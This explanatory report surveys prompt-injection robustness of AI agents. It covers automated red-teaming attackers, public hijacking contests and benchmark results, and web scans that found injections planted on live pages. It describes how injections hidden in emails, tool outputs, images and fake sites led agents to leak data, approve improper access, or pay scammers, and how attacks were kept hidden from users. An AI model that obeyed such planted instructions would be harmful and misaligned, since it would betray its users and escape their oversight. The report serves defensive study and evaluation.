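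This example supports OpenAI's case for automated red-teaming fairly well, because the attacker found a weakness that earlier training had missed and further training removed most of it. It also means OpenAI was for a time offering a model that one type of attack could break more than 90% of the time.

To check whether GPT-5.6 had become safer only by refusing more, OpenAI also ran general capability tests and tasks designed to reveal excessive refusals. It reports that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected, but published much less detail about these checks than about the attacks.

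### Limits of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests. It has not released GPT-Red, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work or test GPT-Red on another company's agent. GPT-Red also began as GPT-5.5, a close relative of the models it attacks, so it may miss some of the same attacks they do. An attacker built on a different model might find them.

GPT-Red was trained with models only up to GPT-5.5. In the repeated contest it could practice on GPT-5.6 within a scenario, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6 over many scenarios, which is the kind of training that broke Meta SecAlign. OpenAI expects each more robust model to be more useful for training the next attacker, which should then find new weaknesses. If so, the success rate below 4 percent measures GPT-5.6 against an attacker that OpenAI already planned to improve on.

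The company tested the models without the safeguards its products use. Wallace and colleagues note that this makes the success rates higher than a real attacker would achieve. The restrictions on GPT-Red lower the rates, because it had to work through one tool response or a few files, while a real attacker could plant text in several places, such as an email and the web page it links to.

GPT-Red can hide instructions in images, and produced one that looked like an ordinary coffee shop receipt. But it had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so the results for GPT-5.6 are strongest for injections that consist of a single piece of text.

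### Results for GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after further training of the same kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's tests and on one by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, indirect injection | One attempt succeeds | 3.77% | 0.21% |
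| OpenAI, direct injection | One attempt succeeds | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | At least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI, simulated message board | The agent follows planted instructions | 52% | 0% |

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on direct injection comes from OpenAI's earlier announcement, so that row may not be an exact comparison.

Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's indirect test, but about a third as often on Gray Swan's. Part of this difference comes from how each test counts failures. If Gray Swan's 15 attempts were independent, its figures would imply that each attempt succeeded about 2.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6 percent against Astra, which is still less than a fourfold improvement.

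A likely reason for the rest is that Astra had trained against automated attackers like the one in OpenAI's test. How well Astra resists real attackers depends on how far that training carries over, and Gray Swan's test is a better guide because its attacks came from a different source. But this is only one comparison, and the two tests also used different scenarios.

Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first months of 2026. The selection probably makes them stronger than a typical injection. But the people who wrote them could not have practiced on Astra, which came out months later, so an adaptive attacker might break more than 8.5 percent of the scenarios. OpenAI also calls the tested version of Astra a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so training may not account for all of the improvement.

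Astra's resistance does not extend to every model in its family. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same test as for Astra, indirect injections succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra, and GPT-6 Sol is only slightly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol was. Users would therefore need to know which GPT-6 model an agent runs on to judge how well it resists prompt injection.

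The message board experiment in the last row of the table comes from a different part of the system card, on unwanted communication between agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could still reach a simulated message board, which contained instructions such as disclosing private information or approving improper access. Both models almost always found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them.

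These instructions are indirect prompt injections too. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the scenario to bring out the behavior, so the 52 percent figure doesn't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would be hijacked in ordinary use. Still, the same model had resisted more than 96 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, possibly because GPT-Red hid its injections in material the agent needed for its task, such as emails and search results, while a stuck agent found what looked like help from other agents on the board. OpenAI's staff designed the experiment after studying how the company's models had behaved in a real security incident. Studying such incidents is one way people can find a class of attack that an automated attacker has missed.

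## Competitions, benchmarks and system cards for current models

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark come from public contests, in which anyone can compete for prize money by trying to hijack an agent. AI developers help pay for the contests and use the benchmark to compare new models. Anthropic has also published a series of results from testing coding, computer-use and browser agents against automated attackers.

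### The 2025 and 2026 contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect attacks, planted in something the agent read, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 5.7 percent for direct attacks, which entrants typed to the agent. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark called ART. Ten tries with attacks from this benchmark were enough to succeed against most models in nearly every scenario.

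A second contest, in late 2025, tested only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. About 3 percent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios, and the published results include 37 of them. In 18 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as online shopping or health care. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and mouse clicks. Entrants controlled one passage in the material the agent was about to read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action would count as a success. Few real attackers would know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their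 results an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

In most scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user. Users tend to read only an agent's final answer, so a hijacked agent that reports success is more dangerous than one that mentions something odd. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the final answer revealed the attack.

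Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools (4.8 percent), followed by those operating a graphical interface (3.1 percent) and those writing code (2.5 percent).

The concealment rule lowers these figures considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5, about 24 percent passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of all attempts, four times its official rate. The higher figures matter too, because a file is still stolen even if the agent mentions it afterward.

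For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so entrants did not run out of working attacks, even against Opus 4.5. But they were free to switch scenarios, and 24 of the 37 scenarios never produced a success against Opus 4.5. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on that model, an average of around 320 per scenario, though some scenarios must have received far fewer.

Gray Swan sells security testing to AI companies. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all had models in the contest, co-wrote the paper, and those companies and Amazon helped design the scenarios. No one from Google, whose model did worst, was a co-author. But the contest site hid the models' names from entrants and shuffled their order, and software checked the harmful action in nearly all scenarios, so it would have been hard to favor one company while the contest was running.

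The comparison between models is imperfect because the organizers turned off extended reasoning, or "thinking", for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Entrants also spread their effort unevenly, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the totals.

### Reused attacks and the role of capability

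Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each on every model that could run its scenario. The attacks worked 53 percent of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already broken. The selection included 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, and these worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 never worked on Opus 4.5. The 2025 contest and the replays by Jain and colleagues had shown the same pattern. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore learn little about its weaknesses.

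Attacks often failed when retried on the model they had originally broken. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these attacks worked again, about the same share as for some of the weakest models. An attack that worked once in a contest is therefore far from certain to work on another person's agent.

Some attacks needed very little adjustment for new targets. One template, with a few words changed, accounted for 63 of the selected attacks and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five such templates, and in four cases a single entrant had written all the versions. They think the templates exploit something common to the way developers train models to follow instructions. An attacker can reuse a template like this on many targets with little extra work, but once developers know about it, it is an obvious thing to train against. The organizers gave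 each company the successful attacks on its own models, so later models from those companies may have trained on them.

More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success fell in perfect step with rising scores. With only 13 models, this result is compatible with anything from a strong link to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, with rates of 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5.

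*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found little relation between capability and robustness, while Panfilov and colleagues found a close relation for automated jailbreaks. The contest results suggest that safety training now differs enough between models to hide most of the effect of capability.

Thinking may help models resist attacks somewhat. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the reused attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time with thinking and 35 percent without. In the 2025 contest, thinking made a slight difference to one Claude model and almost none to OpenAI's o3-mini.

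### What AgentDojo and other fixed tests measure

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is probably the most cited benchmark for prompt injection. Each test case pairs a task from the user with a task from an attacker. The benchmark plants the attacker's instruction in something that one of the agent's tools returns, such as an email, then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The results give both a utility score and an attack success rate.

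AgentDojo separates the test environment from the attack, so researchers can use their own attacks. Many developers instead report results for its standard templates. These have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them, deliberately or not. A low attack success rate on the templates is therefore weak evidence that a model resists other attacks, as Nasr and colleagues showed with an adaptive search on the same benchmark.

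AgentDojo also leaves out much of what agents now do. Dziemian and colleagues compare benchmarks and note that AgentDojo does not cover coding or graphical interfaces, does not require attacks to stay hidden, and is not regularly updated.

Harder collections of attacks also become too easy for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's capabilities and safety published with it, says the company has stopped reporting results on ART, where Claude models had been at or near a perfect score for several releases. A year earlier, ten tries from that collection had broken almost every model in almost every scenario, so resistance to that kind of attack has clearly improved.

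Gray Swan has continued to run contests to keep its tests current, and each round supplies new attacks for the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

### Claude models on the contest attacks

Anthropic sells its largest model under two names. Mythos is for vetted customers, and Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Opus and Sonnet are separate models, and Sonnet is the less capable of the two.

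The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded on Gray Swan's benchmark. The first column of results comes from the Opus 5 card of July 2026, and the second from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September.

| Model | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
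| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Best model from another company | 16.5% | 9.2% |

In the September test, single attempts succeeded 0.1 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4 percent against Opus 5. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been hijacked within 15 attempts 20 percent of the time, ten times as often as Opus 5. The later GPT-6 Astra was hijacked 8.5 percent of the time on a set of 1,810 attacks, and Anthropic's September set had 1,804. If the two sets are nearly the same, Fable 5.1 was about eight times as hard to hijack as Astra. However, the two companies' models ran with different safeguards, which may explain part of the gap.

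Opus 5's failure rate more than doubled between July and September, although the model did not change. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September figures also include "fallbacks", in which a classifier that screens for hacking or biology requests switches the conversation to an older model. The 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 is therefore comparable with the other September figures but not with the July ones.

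Gray Swan ran these tests, using attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets in the contests, since entrants tailor their attacks to the models they target. This makes the comparison fairer, but nobody had practiced on Fable 5.1 before attacking it. In the 2025 contest data, attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on the strongest ones, so someone able to practice on Fable 5.1 would probably achieve a success rate above 1 percent.

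### Coding agents against a stronger attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. For coding agents, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios. It then runs Shade against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, without first training it against those models.

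In September, Anthropic reported results for both the existing version of Shade and a new one trained longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt against models with thinking turned on. "Probes" are safeguards that inspect what each tool returns and flag likely injections before the model acts.

| Model | Old Shade, July | Old Shade, September | New Shade | New Shade, with probes |
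|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | 0.45% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The new attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3 percent to over 90 percent in the same 40 scenarios. The low July figure therefore depended heavily on the attacker's limits. Anthropic rightly calls the new test highly permissive, since few real attackers could rehearse against a copy of the exact task. But developers who publish a rate below 1 percent against an automated attacker usually cannot know whether a better attacker would succeed 2 percent or 90 percent of the time.

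The rise between July and September also occurred because Anthropic tested the models alone in July but included their fallbacks in September. Coding tasks often set off the hacking classifier, so Opus 4.8, the older model used as the fallback, answered 57 percent of the requests sent to Opus 5 and 99 percent of those sent to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had done much worse against Shade in July, at 7.03 percent, so Fable 5's 9.70 percent almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. The hacking classifier had therefore made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

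In the test with the new Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. All the successful attacks came from requests that Opus 4.8 answered. This is encouraging, but the classifier chose which requests to hand to Opus 4.8, and these may have included the most dangerous attacks. The test can't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled those.

The probes cut the new Shade's per-attempt success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths. They helped much less against an attacker with 200 attempts, which still succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 scenarios and against Fable 5.1 in 36. Anthropic does not publish false alarm rates alongside these results, so it is unclear how much ordinary work the probes interrupt.

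With the probes off, Sonnet 5 resisted both versions of Shade best, although it is the least capable model in the table. In the 2025 contest, by contrast, more capable Claude models resisted attacks better. One possible reason for the difference is that Shade trained on models more like Opus. Another is that Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the old Shade's tests.

Anthropic also corrected an error in its earlier system cards. Runs of Claude 5 models labeled "without thinking" had used thinking because a default setting had changed. With thinking turned off, Sonnet 5 failed 40.30 percent of the time against the new Shade, about twice as often as with thinking on.

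### Computer use and the effect of 200 tries

An agent that operates a graphical interface reads whatever is on the screen, including advertisements and messages from strangers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that when Opus 4.6 was attacked in this setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6 percent of scenarios.

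If each try had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, 0.822^*n* of the scenarios would have remained unbroken after *n* tries. Attackers would have broken more than 78.6 percent of scenarios after eight tries and practically all of them after 200. But more than a fifth survived 200 tries, so the tries cannot have been independent with equal chances. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or the attacker must have kept trying variations of attacks that had already failed on the same scenario.

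Later results show the same thing more directly because Anthropic also reports how many scenarios were broken. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, after practicing on those scenarios. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from the September card and include fallbacks. The others come from the July card.

| Model, with thinking | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken, of 14 | Success per attempt, with probes |
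|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 | 5.11% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 | 1.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07% |

Opus 5's rate of 0.54 percent amounts to 15 successful attacks, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5 percent of attacks worked. If every attack had instead had an independent 0.54 percent chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would be expected to break within 200 tries. The concentration helps the developer, since one weakness is easier to find and repair than nine, but the average greatly understates the risk to a user whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario.

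Fable 5.1 failed twice in 2,800 attempts, and one of those failures came from the fallback model. Its failure rate per attempt is lower than Opus 5's, but there were too few failures to rank the two. Anthropic has not published a result for the new version of Shade in this setting, so it is too early to conclude that computer use has become safer than coding.

The probes helped less in computer use than in coding. With Opus 4.8, they reduced the old Shade's success rate from 7.03 to 2.09 percent in coding but only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent in computer use. Screenshots may be harder to inspect than text.

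### Browser agents

Anthropic runs its own tests of browser agents. Professional testers attack the agents, and a program checks whether each attack worked. Anthropic has repeatedly replaced the set of scenarios. The figures for the earliest set come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. In the July and September tests, the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario.

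| Test | Model, with thinking | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, 148 scenarios | Opus 4.6 | 80% | 7% |
| April, 148 scenarios | Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 4.8 | 63% | 0.8% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Mythos 5 | 55% | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 9% | 0% |
| July, 129 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 7% | 0% |
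| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5 | 16% | 0.9% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Opus 5 | 6% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Sonnet 5 | 2% | 0% |
| September, 110 scenarios | Fable 5.1 | 9% | 0% |

Rows from different months are not comparable. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, yet one failed in 55 percent of scenarios in July and the other in 16 percent in September. The new scenarios and the inclusion of fallbacks changed the failure rate more than most new models have.

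In the July and September tests, the safeguards were "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it, so an attack has to get past both. Auto mode stopped every attack in most tests, and the only successful attack on Fable 5 came after a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests in its Cowork product, which always has the probes on, so the column without safeguards is mainly useful for comparing models.

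These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because, for the September test, Anthropic generated the attacks by testing Opus 4.7 and then reused them on newer models. An attacker who practiced on a current model with auto mode running might find a weakness that these attacks did not expose, as the new Shade did in coding.

Newer models have also sometimes been less robust than earlier ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use tests, making it less robust there than the model it followed. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in slightly more browser scenarios than against Opus 5, which was already available. The September results are therefore an unreliable guide to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

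Anthropic decides which tests to run on its models and when to replace them, and it has a commercial interest in the results. Even so, it published the 91 percent failure rate for Opus 5 less than six weeks after releasing the model, and it plans to use the attacker that produced that result as its main coding test. Earlier system cards also included a live contest in which outsiders attacked the newest Claude model, but the contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation in July.

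By November, Gray Swan was running a broader test of this kind, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection and other leading developers sponsored the three-week public contest, which offered large prizes. Entrants attacked agents in the software that companies use to run them, so the results should reflect product safeguards as well as the models.

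## Injections found on the open web

Contests and company tests show what attackers can do with prize money, practice or a well-trained model. Several groups have also searched real websites for injections people have planted. They found them on a tiny share of pages, and most were pranks or attempts to keep AI systems away.

### What the scans found

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The pages came from the October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. Two reviewers confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

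The other matches were mostly harmless text, such as tutorials that quote injections to explain them. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands the article quotes. A program that searches for instructions to AI could easily count that note as an attack.

The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, roughly equivalent to websites. A server can be set to add the same injection to every page it sends, so a page count greatly overstates the number of people involved. The websites' operators placed 81 percent of the injections. Comments and other posts by visitors, the route in the sourdough example, accounted for only 220 injections on 127 pages.

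A later scan looked only at response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot for the security company Signals Corps. Headers from 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, but nearly all of them directed agents to something useful, such as a guide to the site. Only 30 sites attempted an injection.

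Some websites also publish llms.txt, a guidance file for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files. A search for known phrases flagged ten as serious injections, of which four were genuine. Signals Corps found two injection attempts in a similar search of 113,457 sites.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. Google searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. It reported a 32 percent increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no counts. A rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32 percent, so it is hard to know how much the increase matters. Unit 42 drew its cases from its own company's monitoring and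 likewise did not estimate how common injections are on the web as a whole.

At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an injection about once every four months. Agents do not read random pages, however. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, but an attacker can try to push a page up the search results for the tasks that agents perform. The count is also a minimum, since it includes only injections that used phrases on the researchers' list.

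### What people wanted the injections to do

Khodayari and colleagues also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which can find machines that no web page links to. This brought their total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The table shows what these injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
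|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, usually by making them output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

**Pranks.** Andrews classified 22 of the 30 sites with header injections as pranks. Genuine injections in Common Crawl's study include instructions for the AI to become a catgirl and to be a dog. Google found similar jokes, such as hidden instructions for an AI to change its tone.

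**Keeping AI away.** Many site owners object to companies collecting their text, and some write instructions telling AI systems to stop reading or to produce garbage. Others try to catch bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. These injections go against the wishes of whoever runs the AI, but most of the people who write them are defending their own sites and have no interest in a user's files.

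**Search manipulation.** The flour advertisement in the sourdough example is one case. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to recommend products, cite a particular page or give only positive reviews, along with 48 attempts to promote job candidates. Some cases are more serious than ordinary marketing. Unit 42 found a phishing site that impersonated a betting company and contained instructions for AI systems to recommend the site.

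Some injections found on the open web are experiments or demonstrations. One of the four in Common Crawl's study came from a security researcher who was collecting evidence for a bug report. Google's published example of attempted data theft was a site author's experiment. News reports often cover demonstrations too. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July, but the teams were exposing weaknesses and had not caught criminals using them.

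**Attempted theft and damage.** Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted the model's standing instructions and four targeted other secrets. Another 157, counted under disruption in the table, were meant to make the agent run commands, including some that would delete files or databases. Unit 42 rates attacks like these critical because of the harm they would do if they worked. Google considered a similar attempt to delete files unlikely to succeed. An agent that can only read pages could not delete the files.

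Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injections found on the web. They took 100 different injections, presented each page in four formats, and asked 13 models to summarize it. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. Small models followed injections most often, in 8 percent of trials when the page was reduced to plain text. Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 trials. These rates are far below those of adaptive attacks in the laboratory. However, a summarizing model has no tools to misuse, and some small models failed because the page was too long for them.

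### Fraud campaigns and evidence of losses

The most elaborate injection that Unit 42 describes was on a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text told AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page. The page contained 24 injection attempts, disguised in many ways. Unit 42 first reported it in December 2025 and called it the first known real injection aimed at an AI advertising reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real reviewer.

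In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, criminals built a page that looked like documentation for programming software and raised its ranking in search results. Hidden instructions on the page told coding agents to buy a $3 license key by sending cryptocurrency to the criminals. The second campaign used a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

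Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, using 26 models. According to a news report (Mascellino, 2026), four of the models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one, but no model did when the real site was available for comparison.

These tests show that the payment scam could work on some agents, but they don't show whether it did in practice. SC Media reported that the criminals' wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount requested on the page. The criminals may have had other wallets, and the payments could have come from people, since the same site tried to scam human developers.

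OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The OECD labels the summary AI-generated, and the wallet evidence does not support the claim. No public report appears to identify anyone who lost money or data to an injection found by these scans.

Criminals seem to be taking more interest in prompt injection. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) reported ten verified injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents through prompt injection. Such tools could matter a great deal, because one skilled developer can supply many customers who could not write an attack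 themselves. But none of the scans traced an injection on a live page to a criminal tool.

Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, Forcepoint and Signals Corps all sell products that protect against these attacks, so they benefit when the threat looks serious, which is a reason to give their counts more weight than their descriptions. For example, Unit 42 wrote that injection was "being actively weaponized" but acknowledged that it had not confirmed that the attack in its most prominent case succeeded. Andrews's finding that most header injections were pranks is more convincing because it does little to help sell security software. The studies by Khodayari and colleagues and by Common Crawl did not come from security companies.

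### Whether models wrote the injections

None of these sources shows that an attacker used a model to refine an injection against a particular agent, as automated attackers do in laboratories. There is a little evidence that software wrote some of the injected text.

The clearest example comes from Google, which found a long instruction promoting a business that was "seemingly generated by an automated SEO suite", a marketing tool for improving search rankings. Google was not certain of this, and such a suite might fill in a template without using a language model. The fake advertisement that Unit 42 found had a numbered label for each disguise in its code. A coding assistant might have written the labels, but so might a person keeping track of 24 attempts.

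The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found look more like the result of copying. 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of them. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, probably because the same person or software had set them up. The injections also changed slowly. When the researchers looked up copies of the affected pages from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection. An attacker using a model to keep up with new defenses would presumably have replaced the text more often.

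However, this evidence is biased toward handwritten attacks. The scans searched for well-known phrases, which people copy from each other. A model trained to get past detectors would learn to avoid those phrases, so its injections are the ones these scans would be most likely to miss.

It is also hard to tell whether a person or a model wrote a short piece of text, such as a one-sentence instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Common Crawl found leftover ChatGPT citation markers in 287 guidance files, which is good evidence that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer. But the markers show only that a model wrote part of each file, and a careful attacker would delete them.

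Better evidence would have to come from outside the text. A company that runs a language model could find accounts using it to write injections, or investigators could obtain a criminal's tools and records. Researchers could also watch an attacker's pages over time. If the wording repeatedly changed within hours of a patch, that would suggest automation, though a person working quickly could do the same.

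### Why real attacks may be cruder than laboratory ones

The simplest explanation is that most people who plant injections have different goals from laboratory attackers. A website owner who wants to annoy scrapers, for example, has no reason to run thousands of queries to improve one sentence.

Criminals have had little reason to try harder. Google points out that even hijacked AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. An attack on a public page is profitable only if enough of the agents that read the page are vulnerable and have access to something valuable. Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections targeted crawlers and scrapers, which collect text and usually have no access to bank accounts. Google expects attacks to increase as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to reduce their costs.

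Criminals can also use established methods of defrauding people instead. The fake documentation page could earn money from human developers even if no agent paid, so the injection was probably a low-effort addition to an ordinary scam. The low price may have been deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that payments of $1 to $5 might avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that users set for agents. But at $3 per victim, a criminal needs many victims to justify much development work.

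Attackers on the open web also get little feedback. Someone who plants instructions on a page usually cannot tell whether an agent ignored them, tried to follow them and failed, or never visited the page.

An attacker can sometimes get around this obstacle by writing an injection that tells the agent to contact a server the attacker controls. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test of this on a researcher's own website in April 2026. Each page carried one of three hidden prompts, chosen at random, with instructions for agents to contact the site and give their names. The site logged 59 requests in 11 days, and the researcher excluded 11 of them as tests. Some of the rest may have come from ordinary crawlers that follow any address they find, so the researcher required the agent's name for full confirmation. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 hosts that worked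 as traps of this general kind.

An attacker can learn from a request like this when an injection has worked, but not why the others failed. The attacker can learn more by subscribing to a commercial agent and testing injections on it privately.

Attackers can learn more easily from AI reviewers. A scammer who submits an advertisement soon finds out whether the reviewer approved it, and approval is worth money because it lets the advertisement reach human victims. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a similar attempt by people running proxy services on the company's platform. They had filled a script with thousands of lines of notices, in several languages, assuring AI code reviewers that the script was harmless. Cloudflare sells security services too, but it found this script on its own platform. The repetition suggests that the writers were relying on volume rather than skill,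 at least in this case.

### Attacks that the scans would miss

The other possible explanation is that serious attacks are happening undetected. The scans cannot rule this out, because Common Crawl does not collect private email, company documents, pages that require a login or, according to Google, most social media. An attacker would look for a particular company's agent in these places. Unit 42 mentions earlier cases of hidden text in résumés and academic papers, which people send directly to the organization they want to influence.

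A malicious website can show an injection only to agents and send ordinary text to everyone else. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. There is no sign that these sites used this to attack agents, but identifying AI bots is the first step in such an attack. The scans by Khodayari and colleagues also could not read instructions inside images, and they probably missed most instructions in languages other than English.

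Common Crawl's monthly snapshots can also miss pages that exist for only a few days. The archive is therefore more likely to include jokes that stay up for years than fraud that disappears once a security company reports it.

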